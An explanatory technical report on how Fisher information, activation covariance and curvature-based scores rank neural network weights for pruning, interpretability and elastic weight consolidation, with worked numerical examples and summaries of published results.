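# Fisher information and activation covariance as measures of which neural network weights matter

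## Weights, data and second-moment summaries

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations, and training sets the numbers, called weights, that those operations use. A large language model has billions of them. Engineers need to measure which weights matter so they can shrink such a model or teach it something new without damaging what it already does. Researchers also need this to explain how the model works. All the weights can be inspected directly, but a weight has an effect only when the network runs on an input, and the size of the effect depends on that input. Can we tell what a network's weights do without the data it runs on? If not, how much data do we need?

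Second-moment summaries are a common compromise between using no data and keeping all of it. To make one, researchers run the network on a sample, average the products of certain numbers computed inside it, and discard the sample. The resulting table of averages does not grow with the amount of data. The two main examples are Fisher information, which averages squared gradients, and activation covariance, which averages products of a layer's inputs. These summaries can also be shared when privacy rules forbid sharing the data itself. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, compute them once for each task and share them in place of the training data.

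### Layers, losses and features

Most weights in a modern network are in layers of the form y = Wx, where x is a vector of input numbers, W is a matrix of weights, and the entry Wᵢⱼ multiplies input j in the sum that gives output i. The numbers in x and y are called activations, and the network computes them anew for every input. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so each layer has one vector x per token. The model's output distribution gives a probability for every token that might come next. The loss is a single number that measures how poorly that distribution predicted the real next token, and the gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight or activation changes.

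Pruning saves memory by setting weights to zero, and quantization does so by storing them at lower numerical precision. Methods for both usually compute their statistics on a small sample of text called the calibration set. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) used 128 sequences of web text to prune models with up to 70 billion weights.

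A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French", often as a direction in the space of activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data and found that, when features were rare, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions. They did this by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add to the definition the condition that some decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

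### Three levels of evidence

**Weights alone.** A network's weights and architecture together determine its output for every possible input. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read the raw weights of other networks. With ordinary code to chain the steps together, it reproduced those networks' outputs with 99% accuracy. A second version, trained without any backdoored networks, was used to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. It scored 0.81 on a mixed set of attacks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The networks it read had about 2,000 parameters each, and nobody has shown that the approach scales to models of practical size.

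Weights don't record which inputs actually occur. For example, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, rewrote a one-layer language model as direct connections between tokens, features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to a next token was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The connection can therefore only make predictions worse, and it exists because the model squeezes many connections through few dimensions. Someone reading the weights would take it for something the model had learned. In the same model, though, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on exactly the outputs one would expect, so size is not always misleading.

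Adding a second-moment summary of a small amount of data can give a much better ranking of weights than size alone. When Sun and colleagues removed the smallest half of the weights in LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, its mean accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9%. When they instead ranked each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input, accuracy fell only to 54.2%. The second ranking's advantage was about 12 points in the model with 13 billion parameters and 10 points in the one with 30 billion. It was smallest at 65 billion, where accuracy was 62.7% with the first ranking and 66.7% with the second, compared with 67.0% for the intact model.

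The approach that takes the most computation measures a weight's effect on each token. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero, run the network again over a body of text, and measure how much the output distribution changes at every position. A language model then proposes a short rule describing the positions where the weight mattered, and the rule is accepted only if it also works on new text. Rules passed this test for about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two networks trained to have few nonzero weights, and for 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary networks. Other methods produce a graph of the connections active on a single prompt. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say that their group turned to these graphs largely to avoid spurious connections like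 the one from "IN" to "utions".

The storage needs differ a good deal. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs they are as follows.

| Evidence | What one stores | Count of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | W | 16.8 million |
| Weights and the average square of each input | W and 4,096 averages | 16.8 million |
| Weights and the full activation covariance A | W and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 33.6 million |
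| Weights and every input | W and 4,096 numbers per token | 82 billion for 20 million tokens |

For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the matrix A has about 16.8 million entries, however many tokens go into the average. The raw activations of 4,096 tokens contain the same number of entries. A takes up 67 megabytes in 32-bit precision. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) averaged over roughly 20 million tokens, so for a layer of this width their summary would be about 5,000 times smaller than the activations it summarizes.

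A summary of fixed size can still be large. The full Fisher matrix, which describes how much the output distribution changes when the weights change, has an entry for every pair of weights. For this one layer, that is 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, so practical methods replace it with something smaller, often a pair of matrices the size of A. Even these can be too large at a model's final layer, which has one output per token in the vocabulary. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) puts a single second-moment matrix over 128,256 outputs at about 61 GiB (66 GB).

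### A large weight and a small one

A neuron with two inputs is enough to show why the ranking changes when data comes in. Sun and colleagues use such a neuron to motivate their method; the numbers here are made up. Let

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.1.

Suppose x₁ equals 1 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on the rest, while x₂ equals 5 on every token. Judged by magnitude, w₁ is twenty times as important as w₂, so a method that deletes the smallest weights removes w₂.

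The score that Sun and colleagues propose, under the name Wanda, multiplies the magnitude of a weight by the norm of its input over the calibration set. Up to a constant factor that leaves the ranking alone, this is

score(wⱼ) = |wⱼ| · √E[xⱼ²],

where E stands for the average over tokens. The average of x₁² is 0.0001, with square root 0.01, so w₁ scores 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. For w₂ the score is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The order has reversed, and w₂ now leads by a factor of 25.

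This is the right answer for the average token. Squaring the score gives exactly the mean squared change in y when the weight is set to zero, which is 0.0004 for w₁ and 0.25 for w₂. But on the one token in 10,000 where x₁ is active, deleting w₁ shifts y by 2, while deleting w₂ never shifts it by more than 0.5. Whether that rare shift matters depends on what the rest of the network does with y, which neither score measures. The data-weighted score also depends on which tokens are sampled. If the rare tokens occur independently, a calibration set of 5,000 tokens has about a 61% chance of containing none of them, in which case the score of w₁ is exactly zero.

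### Centred and uncentred second moments

The score above uses the average of xⱼ², which is not the variance. The mean of an input is μⱼ = E[xⱼ]. Its variance σⱼ² is the average squared distance from that mean, and the covariance of two inputs is the average product of their distances from their means. The covariance matrix Σ collects the variances and covariances of all the inputs. Skip the subtraction of the mean and the result is the uncentred second moment, A = E[xxᵀ], whose entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢxⱼ. The two differ by a term built from the means alone:

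E[xxᵀ] = Σ + μμᵀ.

In the two-weight example x₂ has variance zero. Its uncentred second moment is 25, and all of that comes from the mean.

Papers often call the uncentred matrix a covariance. Merullo and colleagues do so for a matrix of activation products averaged over positions, though they also describe its main directions as "uncentered" principal components. Porrello and colleagues use the term "input covariance". *Usable XAI* (2024) calls the matrix an "uncentered covariance", and *Dissecting Hessian* (2020) calls it an "auto-correlation matrix". In work on weight importance, activation covariance usually means A, without centring, and this report uses the term that way from here on.

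One reason to leave the mean in is that a layer multiplies its weights by the uncentred input. As Sweeney points out, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is also a product of the uncentred input and the error at the layer's output. Deleting a weight on an input with a large mean does real damage unless something else compensates.

A bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output, can compensate for a deleted weight. In *STADE*, Coello de Portugal Mecke, Alyoussef and colleagues (2025) work out how this affects pruning. Without a bias, deleting wⱼ leaves a mean squared error of (σⱼ² + μⱼ²)wⱼ². If the bias can be adjusted, adding μⱼwⱼ to it is the best correction and leaves an error of σⱼ²wⱼ². In the example, a bias of 0.5 replaces w₂x₂ exactly on every token, so deleting w₂ adds no error and w₁ becomes the weight to keep. Ranking by magnitude gives the same result, but for a different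 reason.

*STADE* tests the effect of centring on Llama-7B by setting 80% of the weights to zero in one type of layer at a time and measuring perplexity, a gauge of prediction error on which lower is better. Centring improved perplexity slightly in the second layer of the feed-forward blocks, from 10.41 to 10.06, but in the layers that compute the attention values it raised perplexity from 8.40 to 689.74. *STADE* classes the inputs to those layers as having zero mean because they follow a normalization step, but if the mean were zero, centring would not change the scores. Normalization adjusts each token's vector as a whole and does not make each coordinate average to zero across tokens, as the argument requires.

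The mean term, μμᵀ, is often large. When a layer's inputs come from a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, they are never negative, and *Dissecting Hessian* reports that μμᵀ usually dominates Σ, so A is close to a matrix with a single direction. One direction can still dominate after centring. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, measured a middle layer of the small language model Qwen3-0.6B and found 99.5% of the centred variance along one direction, because of a few enormous activations. Rescaling every token's vector to the same length reduced that share to 5.8%. Wang also counted the directions in use during three training runs in which a badly chosen learning rate damaged the model. The count fell in all three runs when computed with centring, but rose in two of them when computed without it. Developers rarely report whether their implementations centre the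 activations.

### Averaging and the quadratic approximation

Judging weights by these summaries can go wrong for two separate reasons. An average of products discards some information, and a local quadratic approximation discards other information.

If W changes by any matrix D, large or small, the mean squared change in a single layer's output y is exactly the trace of DADᵀ. But A does not show how that change is spread over tokens. An input that equals 0.01 on every token has the same mean square as x₁ in the example, which equals 1 on one token in 10,000. Deleting w₁ would shift y by 0.02 on every token in the first case and by 2 on one token in 10,000 in the second, yet the score is 0.02 in both. Merullo and colleagues describe a similar effect in the loss. A passage that a model has memorized makes the loss very sensitive to changes in certain directions in weight space, but these directions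 vary from passage to passage, so they look flat in the average over many passages. Superposition adds a further difficulty, since A does not determine which directions the features occupy.

The quadratic approximation comes in when the aim is to predict the loss, or the output distribution, from a change in the weights. Near the current weights w, a small change δ gives

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

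where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of curvatures, the second derivatives of the loss. The formula is reliable while δ is small. Rounding a weight to a nearby value may well qualify, but pruning moves a weight all the way to zero, and deleting half the weights of a model at once is a long way from where the derivatives were taken.

Quadratic approximation and averaging over tokens can each lose information, and either can occur without the other. Turner and colleagues score each connection in two ways. Their "effectiveness" is a quadratic estimate of how far the output distribution moves, averaged over about 537 million tokens, so it can lose information in both ways. They acknowledge that it relies on a local quadratic approximation. Their "helpfulness" removes the connection, measures the actual change in loss and then averages. This avoids the approximation but still hides differences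 between tokens, and a single connection typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid both problems by deleting the weight and keeping the result for every token. Their method requires a separate run over the text for each weight, which would mean 16.8 million runs for the layer in the table above.

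## What Fisher information measures and how it is estimated

Fisher information measures how far a model's predictions move when its weights move. Let θ stand for the list of all the weights in a network, and p(y|x) for the probability that the network gives to output y on input x. In a language model y is the next token, and in an image classifier it is the class. The Fisher information matrix is

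F = E_x E_{y∼p(y|x)} [∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ],

where ∇ takes the derivative with respect to every weight. The outer average runs over inputs from the data, and the inner one over outputs drawn from the model itself. The labels in the dataset do not appear, so unlabelled inputs are enough. The diagonal entry Fᵢᵢ is the average squared derivative for weight i, and the entry Fᵢⱼ is the average product of the derivatives for weights i and j.

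### Why F measures a change in predictions

The usual measure of how far one distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Between a model with weights θ and the same model with weights θ + δ it is

KL(p_θ‖p_{θ+δ}) = E_x E_{y∼p_θ} [log p_θ(y|x) − log p_{θ+δ}(y|x)].

To second order in δ, the last term is

log p_{θ+δ} ≈ log p_θ + δᵀ∇log p_θ + ½ δᵀ(∇²log p_θ)δ.

The two copies of log p_θ cancel. The first-order term averages to zero, because ∇log p = ∇p/p. Weighting this by p and adding up over all outputs gives the derivative of the total probability, which is always 1. For the second-order term, differentiating ∇p/p once more gives

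∇²log p = ∇²p/p − ∇log p ∇log pᵀ.

The first part averages to zero for the same reason as before, and the second part averages to −F. This leaves

KL(p_θ‖p_{θ+δ}) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

Papers sometimes drop the ½, which doesn't change the ranking of weights. Centring matters a lot for activation covariance, but it has no effect here because the gradients have mean zero when the outputs come from the model. Their second moment and their covariance are therefore the same matrix.

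### A model with one weight

Take a classifier with two classes, a single weight w and p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) as the probability of class 1. The derivative of log p(y|x) is (1 − p)x if y = 1 and −px if y = 0. Averaging the squares with the model's own probabilities gives

F = p(1 − p)²x² + (1 − p)p²x² = p(1 − p)x².

With w = 1 and x = 2, p is 0.881 and F is 0.42. Raising w to 1.1 moves p to 0.900. The true KL divergence is 0.00200, and the formula ½Fδ² gives 0.00210.

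With w = 3 and the same input, the model is nearly certain, with p = 0.9975, and F is only 0.0099. A small change in w hardly alters the prediction, but a large one can. Setting w to zero lowers p to 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.68. The formula gives 0.044, which is 15 times too small, because F describes the curve only near the current value of w, where it is flat, and setting w to zero moves it to where the curve is steep.

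### When F equals the Hessian of the loss

The derivation above shows that F is the average of −∇²log p over outputs drawn from the model. The Hessian H of the training loss, its matrix of second derivatives, is the average of the same quantity over the labels in the dataset. The two are therefore equal if, for each input, the labels occur with the probabilities the model gives them.

They also agree in the one-weight model whatever the labels are, because there the second derivative of −log p is p(1 − p)x² for both classes. Deep networks are different. Their final-layer outputs before conversion to probabilities, called logits, are curved functions of the weights. Writing z for the logits and J for their derivatives with respect to the weights, the chain rule gives

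H = E[Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J] + E[Σ_c (p_c − y_c)∇²z_c],

where y_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The first term is F, in a form that Ke Sun (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, takes as a starting point. The second multiplies the model's errors by the curvature of the logits. It disappears if the errors are zero or average out. Otherwise H can have directions of negative curvature, which F never has. If the model predicts every training label with complete certainty, F and H are equal, but both are zero.

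### Estimating F from data

**Exact sum over classes.** For each input, this method computes a gradient for every possible output, weights its square by the probability the model gives that output, and adds up the results. The only remaining error comes from the choice of inputs, but the amount of computation grows with the number of classes. Ke Sun used this method as the ground truth on 8,192 inputs. With 100 classes, that takes 819,200 backward passes, one per gradient. A language model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens would need 128,256 gradients at every position in the text.

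Sampling one label from the model for each input reduces the computation to one gradient per input. The estimate is right on average, but it is very noisy when the model is confident. In the example with w = 3, a draw gives 0.000024 about 99.75% of the time and 3.98 the rest of the time. The standard deviation of one draw is 20 times the mean, so getting within about 10% of F would take about 40,000 draws. Ke Sun proves that the ratio of standard deviation to mean has no upper limit as probabilities approach 0 or 1.

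**Dataset labels.** Using the label that comes with each input gives the empirical Fisher, which also takes one gradient per input and needs no random draw, but is biased. For the confident model, a correctly labelled input contributes 0.000024, about 1/400 of F, while a mislabelled one contributes 3.98, about 400 times F. One mislabelled input counts as much as 163,000 correctly labelled ones.

Chaudhry and colleagues defended this shortcut in 2018 by arguing that a well-trained model's distribution approaches that of the labels. In the example, that would require 0.25% of such inputs to carry the less likely label. But when a network has fitted all its training labels, no training input carries the less likely label. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) that the conditions for the two matrices to agree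 are unlikely to hold in practice, and that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture second-order information. Martens had warned in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) that the empirical Fisher is a much less useful curvature matrix for optimization.

The error in the empirical Fisher varies widely between networks. Ke Sun compared its diagonal entries with their exact values and averaged the relative errors. The average error was 17% for an image network with an untrained classifier on top, and 54 times the true value for RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. This average counts entries close to zero as much as large ones, so it probably overstates the harm to a method that only needs to find the most important weights.

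Ke Sun's alternative takes about the same amount of compute. It multiplies the log-probability of each class by the square root of its probability and by a random sign, adds these up over a batch, and squares the gradient of the total. Products of different terms have random signs and average to zero, which leaves the squares that make up F. Across six combinations of model and task, its average error was between 11% and 22%.

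**Squared mini-batch gradients.** Software libraries such as PyTorch normally return one gradient for a whole batch of examples, and many programs simply square that. Gradients of opposite sign then cancel before the squaring. If two examples have gradients of 3 and −3 for some weight, the average square is 9 but the square of the average is 0. For a batch of b independent examples, the expected square of the average gradient is

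(mean gradient)² + (variance of the gradients)/b.

At the end of training the mean gradient is close to zero, so squaring the gradient averaged over a batch of b examples gives about 1/b of the empirical Fisher. With batches of 128, every importance score is about 128 times too small, though the ranking of the weights stays the same on average. If the mean gradient is not close to zero, its square can dominate the score, which then reflects the overall slope of the loss.

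Cancellation does not cause this problem when the labels are sampled from the model. Each gradient then has mean zero, so the products between different examples average to zero and only the squares remain. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) use this result in *Fishers for Free?* to explain why a suitably rescaled squared batch gradient is an unbiased estimate with sampled labels but a biased one with dataset labels.

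### The diagonal approximation

Because the full matrix is large, most applications keep only the diagonal. Pruning methods, for example, combine Fᵢᵢ with the square of the weight to estimate how much deleting that weight would increase the loss. This assumes that the effects of deleting different weights add up.

Suppose the logit in the example is (w₁ + w₂)x instead of wx. Every entry of the 2 × 2 matrix F is then f = p(1 − p)x². Raising w₁ by 0.1 and lowering w₂ by 0.1 leaves the logit unchanged, and the full matrix gives δᵀFδ = 0. Raising both by 0.1 gives 0.04f. The diagonal alone gives 0.02f in both cases, so it penalizes the first change, which is harmless, and gives half the correct value for the second. K-FAC, an approximation that includes interactions between weights in the same layer, avoids part of this error but takes more memory and computation than the diagonal.

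### Elastic weight consolidation

A network that learns one task and then trains on another tends to lose the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC) as a remedy in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), which appeared in a journal in 2017. After the old task, one stores the weights θ* and the diagonal of F. Training on the new task then minimizes

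L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value, more strongly for weights with a larger Fᵢᵢ. The number λ sets the balance between preserving performance on the old task and learning the new one.

The formula has a Bayesian derivation. If the two datasets are independent given the weights, Bayes' rule says that

p(θ|D_old, D_new) ∝ p(D_new|θ) p(θ|D_old).

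The negative logarithm of the first factor is the loss on the new data. The second factor holds everything learned from the old data, but nobody can compute it for a large network. EWC uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces this distribution with a Gaussian centred on its peak. The first derivative is zero at the peak, so only the second-order term is left. Replacing the Hessian with F and ignoring any prior on the weights, this gives

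−log p(θ|D_old) ≈ constant + ½ N_old (θ − θ*)ᵀF(θ − θ*),

where N_old is the number of old examples. Keeping only the diagonal of F gives the EWC penalty. If L_new is an average over N_new examples, the derivation even supplies a value for λ, namely N_old/N_new. In practice people tune λ by trial, which also makes up for errors in the scale of F.

The obvious way to add a third task is to keep one penalty for each earlier task, centred on the weights at the end of that task. Ferenc Huszár objected in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017) that a separate penalty for task A then counts A twice. The weights at the end of task B already reflect A, because the penalty for A was in force while the network learned B.

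In an example with one weight, task A's loss has its minimum at 0 with curvature 1, and task B's loss has its minimum at 3 with curvature 2. Training on B with the penalty for A ends at 2, the best compromise. The correct penalty for a third task is centred on 2 and has curvature 1 + 2 = 3. Two separate penalties, centred on 0 and 2, also have a total curvature of 3, but their combined minimum is at 1.33, which is too close to task A's minimum.

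Merging the penalties also saves memory, because one needs to store only the summed importance scores and the latest weights, however many tasks there have been (*Continual Learning With Quasi-Newton Methods*, 2025). Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied to Huszár in 2018, calling the original penalty "empirically valid" in their title. The two positions are compatible, since a penalty that favours older tasks may still work well when forgetting is the main problem.

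### How much the choice of estimator matters

The original EWC paper did not specify how to compute F, and later researchers computed it in different ways, often without reporting which. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared these methods on two standard tests, using the merged penalty. Split MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two classes each, and Split CIFAR-10 does the same with ten classes of small photographs. The network had a separate output layer for each task and was always given the task identity. Van de Ven ran every setting with 30 random seeds and tried a wide range of λ values. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training, with the best λ for each method.

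| How F was computed | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 (± standard error) | Training time, Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all old examples | 99.12% | 84.91% ± 0.65 | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 old examples | 98.93% | 84.57% ± 0.72 | 668 s |
| Sampled labels | 99.12% | 83.77% ± 0.72 | 817 s |
| Dataset labels (empirical) | 99.12% | 83.28% ± 0.77 | 817 s |
| Squared batch gradients, b = 128 | 99.11% | 83.38% ± 0.66 | 667 s |
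| No EWC | 85.41% | 69.53% ± 1.34 | 627 s |

The estimators perform almost equally on Split MNIST. On Split CIFAR-10, the exact method scores 1.6 points higher than the empirical Fisher. Van de Ven calls the differences significant, but if the runs are independent, the standard error of that gap is about 1.0 point, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Every estimator scores roughly 14 points or more above using no penalty. The most useful practical result may be that exact computation on 500 examples (second row) took about as long as squaring batch gradients and scored 1.2 points higher, though that gap is also close to the size of the noise.

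The scale of F made a much clearer difference. On Split MNIST, squared batch gradients needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact method, as expected if averaging within batches shrinks the scores. Someone who copies λ from a paper that used another estimator could therefore conclude that EWC does not work. Two popular continual learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use the batched version.

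Li and colleagues found the same sensitivity with an estimate that takes even less computation. The Adam optimizer already keeps a running average of squared batch gradients during training, and they used it in place of F. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, EWC reached 75.3% with this substitute when it was rescaled and 61.5% when it was not, compared with 76.0% with the empirical Fisher.

Tuning λ cannot correct for the relative weight of different examples. Importance scores come from a model that has just finished training, when it predicts many of the old examples confidently and correctly. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) shows that the gradients on those examples nearly vanish, so the weights behind those predictions get almost no protection from them. If the probability of the correct class is 1 − ε, the example's contribution shrinks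 like ε² in the empirical Fisher but only like ε in the exact F. To fix this, Liu and Chang reverse the sign of the logits while computing the importance scores, which makes a confident correct prediction produce a large gradient.

*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) instead divides each example's squared gradient by the squared size of the gradient at the network's output. In the one-weight model this turns (1 − p)²x² into x², so confidence no longer affects the score. On ImageNet-R, an image classification test, the change raised accuracy by 2.0 points over ordinary EWC (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). Both corrections break the link to KL divergence. This seems acceptable, since the link only holds for small weight changes, and a model can forget a confidently classified example once its weights have moved far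 enough.

### Moving away from the old optimum

The Laplace approximation drops the first-order term because the gradient is zero at the old optimum. Wang, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models*, object that the old weights are generally not an optimum for the new data, so the new loss has a nonzero gradient there, which is the main reason the weights move. This criticism is only partly right about the EWC formula, because EWC keeps the new loss in full, including its gradient, and approximates only the old loss. EWC does drop the old task's gradient, which matters if training on the old task stopped early. The objection applies more strongly to methods that use F alone to decide which weights a new task should change.

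Wang and colleagues propose a method of that kind, called PIECE, which trains only 0.1% of the weights on each new task and freezes the rest. One version, PIECE-F, picks the weights with the largest empirical Fisher on the new data. The other, PIECE-S, uses

Sᵢ = |mean gradient| / √(mean squared gradient + ξ),

where ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is close to 1 when all the examples push the weight in the same direction and close to 0 when they cancel. The cancellation that spoils a batched estimate of F is useful here, because it separates weights that the new task consistently wants to move from weights that merely have large gradients.

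The researchers trained Meta's Llama3-8B on eight tasks in a row, in three different orders. Average scores at the end were 49.1, 45.6 and 44.8 with PIECE-S, against 33.0, 34.3 and 36.9 with EWC. Much of that gap could come from PIECE-S freezing 99.9% of the weights. PIECE-F is a fairer comparison because it freezes just as many. PIECE-S scored 1.0 point lower than PIECE-F in the first order and 7.0 and 8.7 points higher in the other two. All the runs used the same random seed.

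Even with an exact optimum and a perfect estimate, F describes the model only near the weights where it was computed. In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026), a network whose penalty used the full Fisher matrix from the old weights lost more accuracy on the old task than one that stored only the diagonal and obtained the remaining curvature from the network's current state. The paper suggests this happened because the stored matrix becomes misaligned as the weights move. *Unbiased Online Curvature Approximation for Regularized Graph Continual Learning* (Yin, Sun and Wu, 2025) instead recomputes the penalty at the current weights throughout training, with labels sampled from the model. It stores the old weights but no old Fisher matrix. This keeps F up to date, but F is then measured on inputs from the new task rather than on the old-task data the penalty is supposed to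 protect.

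## The cost of removing a weight

Fisher information describes the effect of a small change in a weight. That is enough for elastic weight consolidation, where training on the new task determines how far each weight moves. Pruning sets a deleted weight to zero, so the damage also depends on the weight's original magnitude.

Suppose one weight is 0.01 and has F = 4, and another is 2 and has F = 0.04. The model is far more sensitive to a change in the small weight than to an equal change in the large one. But the formula ½Fδ² gives a KL divergence of 0.0002 for deleting the small weight and 0.08, or 400 times as much, for deleting the large one.

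### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined the importance of a weight as the increase in training loss when one deletes it. Measuring this directly means deleting each weight in turn and running the network again, which they considered far too slow. They started instead from the expansion of the loss around the trained weights:

L(w + δ) − L(w) = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + higher-order terms.

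Three assumptions remove everything but the second sum. Training has reached a minimum, so the gradient g is zero. The change is small enough to ignore the higher-order terms. And H is diagonal, so the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate costs. Deleting weight i means setting δᵢ = −wᵢ, which gives

cost of deleting wᵢ ≈ ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ².

Computing all the diagonal entries of H takes about as much work as computing a gradient. One then deletes some of the lowest-scoring weights, retrains the network and repeats.

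Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten digits. Deleting the weights with the lowest scores raised the training loss much less than deleting the smallest weights. The sum of the scores predicted the actual loss well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. After that, the loss rose faster than predicted. They attributed this to neglected interactions between deleted weights and to higher-order terms, which grow as larger weights are deleted. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the weights with hardly any change in performance.

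The zero-gradient assumption is doubtful for any network whose training stopped before the loss reached a minimum. Deleting wᵢ then also changes the loss by about −gᵢwᵢ, which can outweigh the quadratic term when the weight is small. One way to avoid this problem is to compare the pruned network with the original network instead of the labels. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) defines a "behavioral loss" as the mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs. This loss is zero at the original weights and never negative, so its gradient there is zero however long training lasted. The same is true of the KL divergence, so the score ½Fᵢᵢwᵢ² does not require a fully trained model.

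### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped the assumption that H is diagonal and let the remaining weights change to make up for the deleted one. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, finds the weight change δ that minimizes ½δᵀHδ subject to δᵢ = −wᵢ, which sets wᵢ to zero.

With a Lagrange multiplier α for the constraint, one minimizes ½δᵀHδ + α(δᵢ + wᵢ). Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = −αH⁻¹eᵢ, where eᵢ is the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The constraint then requires α = wᵢ/[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ. Substituting this back gives the best change to the weights and its cost:

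δ = −(wᵢ/[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) H⁻¹eᵢ,

cost of deleting wᵢ ≈ wᵢ²/(2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ).

When H is diagonal, [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ is 1/Hᵢᵢ, and the increase in loss from removing a weight is the same as in Optimal Brain Damage. Otherwise the increase is the same or smaller, because adjusting the other weights can partly compensate for the removal.

Suppose a model has three weights, all equal to 1, with H₁₁ = H₂₂ = 1, H₁₂ = 0.9, H₃₃ = 0.6 and no other interactions. This could happen if w₁ and w₂ multiply two inputs that are nearly identical. Optimal Brain Damage gives scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, so it deletes w₃. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives 0.095, 0.095 and 0.3, so it deletes either w₁ or w₂ and raises the other to 1.9. The estimated increase in loss is less than a third of that from deleting w₃.

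Hassibi and Stork found large off-diagonal entries in the Hessian of every problem they studied. One was a nine-weight network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They trained it from several starting points and deleted one weight each time. Pruning by magnitude and Optimal Brain Damage both sometimes deleted a weight the network needed, and in the case the paper shows in detail, retraining could not repair the mistake. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted the correct weight every time. On three small logic benchmarks, the networks it pruned had 14, 15 and 4 weights and matched the accuracy of networks with 58, 39 and 39.

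H⁻¹ takes a lot of memory because it has an entry for every pair of weights. Hassibi and Stork build it up one training example at a time, so they do not need to invert a huge matrix, but they still have to store one. H often has no inverse because some combinations of weights do not affect the loss, so Hassibi and Stork add a small constant to its diagonal. The constant also discourages large compensating changes, for which the quadratic approximation would be unreliable. Pruning methods for language models use less memory and computation by treating each layer separately, with a Hessian computed from the activation covariance.

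### Fisher distance

All these formulas use the curvature at the trained weights, although deletion takes a weight far from there. Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, instead measure the length of the path to zero, using F as the measure of distance at each point along the way. The exact definition calls for the shortest path from the trained model to any model in which wᵢ is zero. They simplify it by assuming that F is diagonal and that only wᵢ changes along the path. For a positive weight this gives

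dᵢ = ∫ √Fᵢᵢ(t) dt, with t running from 0 to wᵢ.

If Fᵢᵢ is constant along the path, the distance is √Fᵢᵢ·|wᵢ|. Half its square is ½Fᵢᵢwᵢ², which is the Optimal Brain Damage score with F in place of H, so the distance and this score rank the weights in the same order. The derivation is new, and it also shows how to improve the estimate.

The researchers tested four versions. The one-shot version computes √Fᵢᵢ·|wᵢ| once, on the trained model. The iterative version recomputes it at every pruning step. The exact-path version also averages Fᵢᵢ over several points between wᵢ and zero, moving one weight at a time, so it requires separate calculations for every weight. The global version avoids these by shrinking all the weights together and computing every Fᵢᵢ at once, but this follows a different path from the one in the formula.

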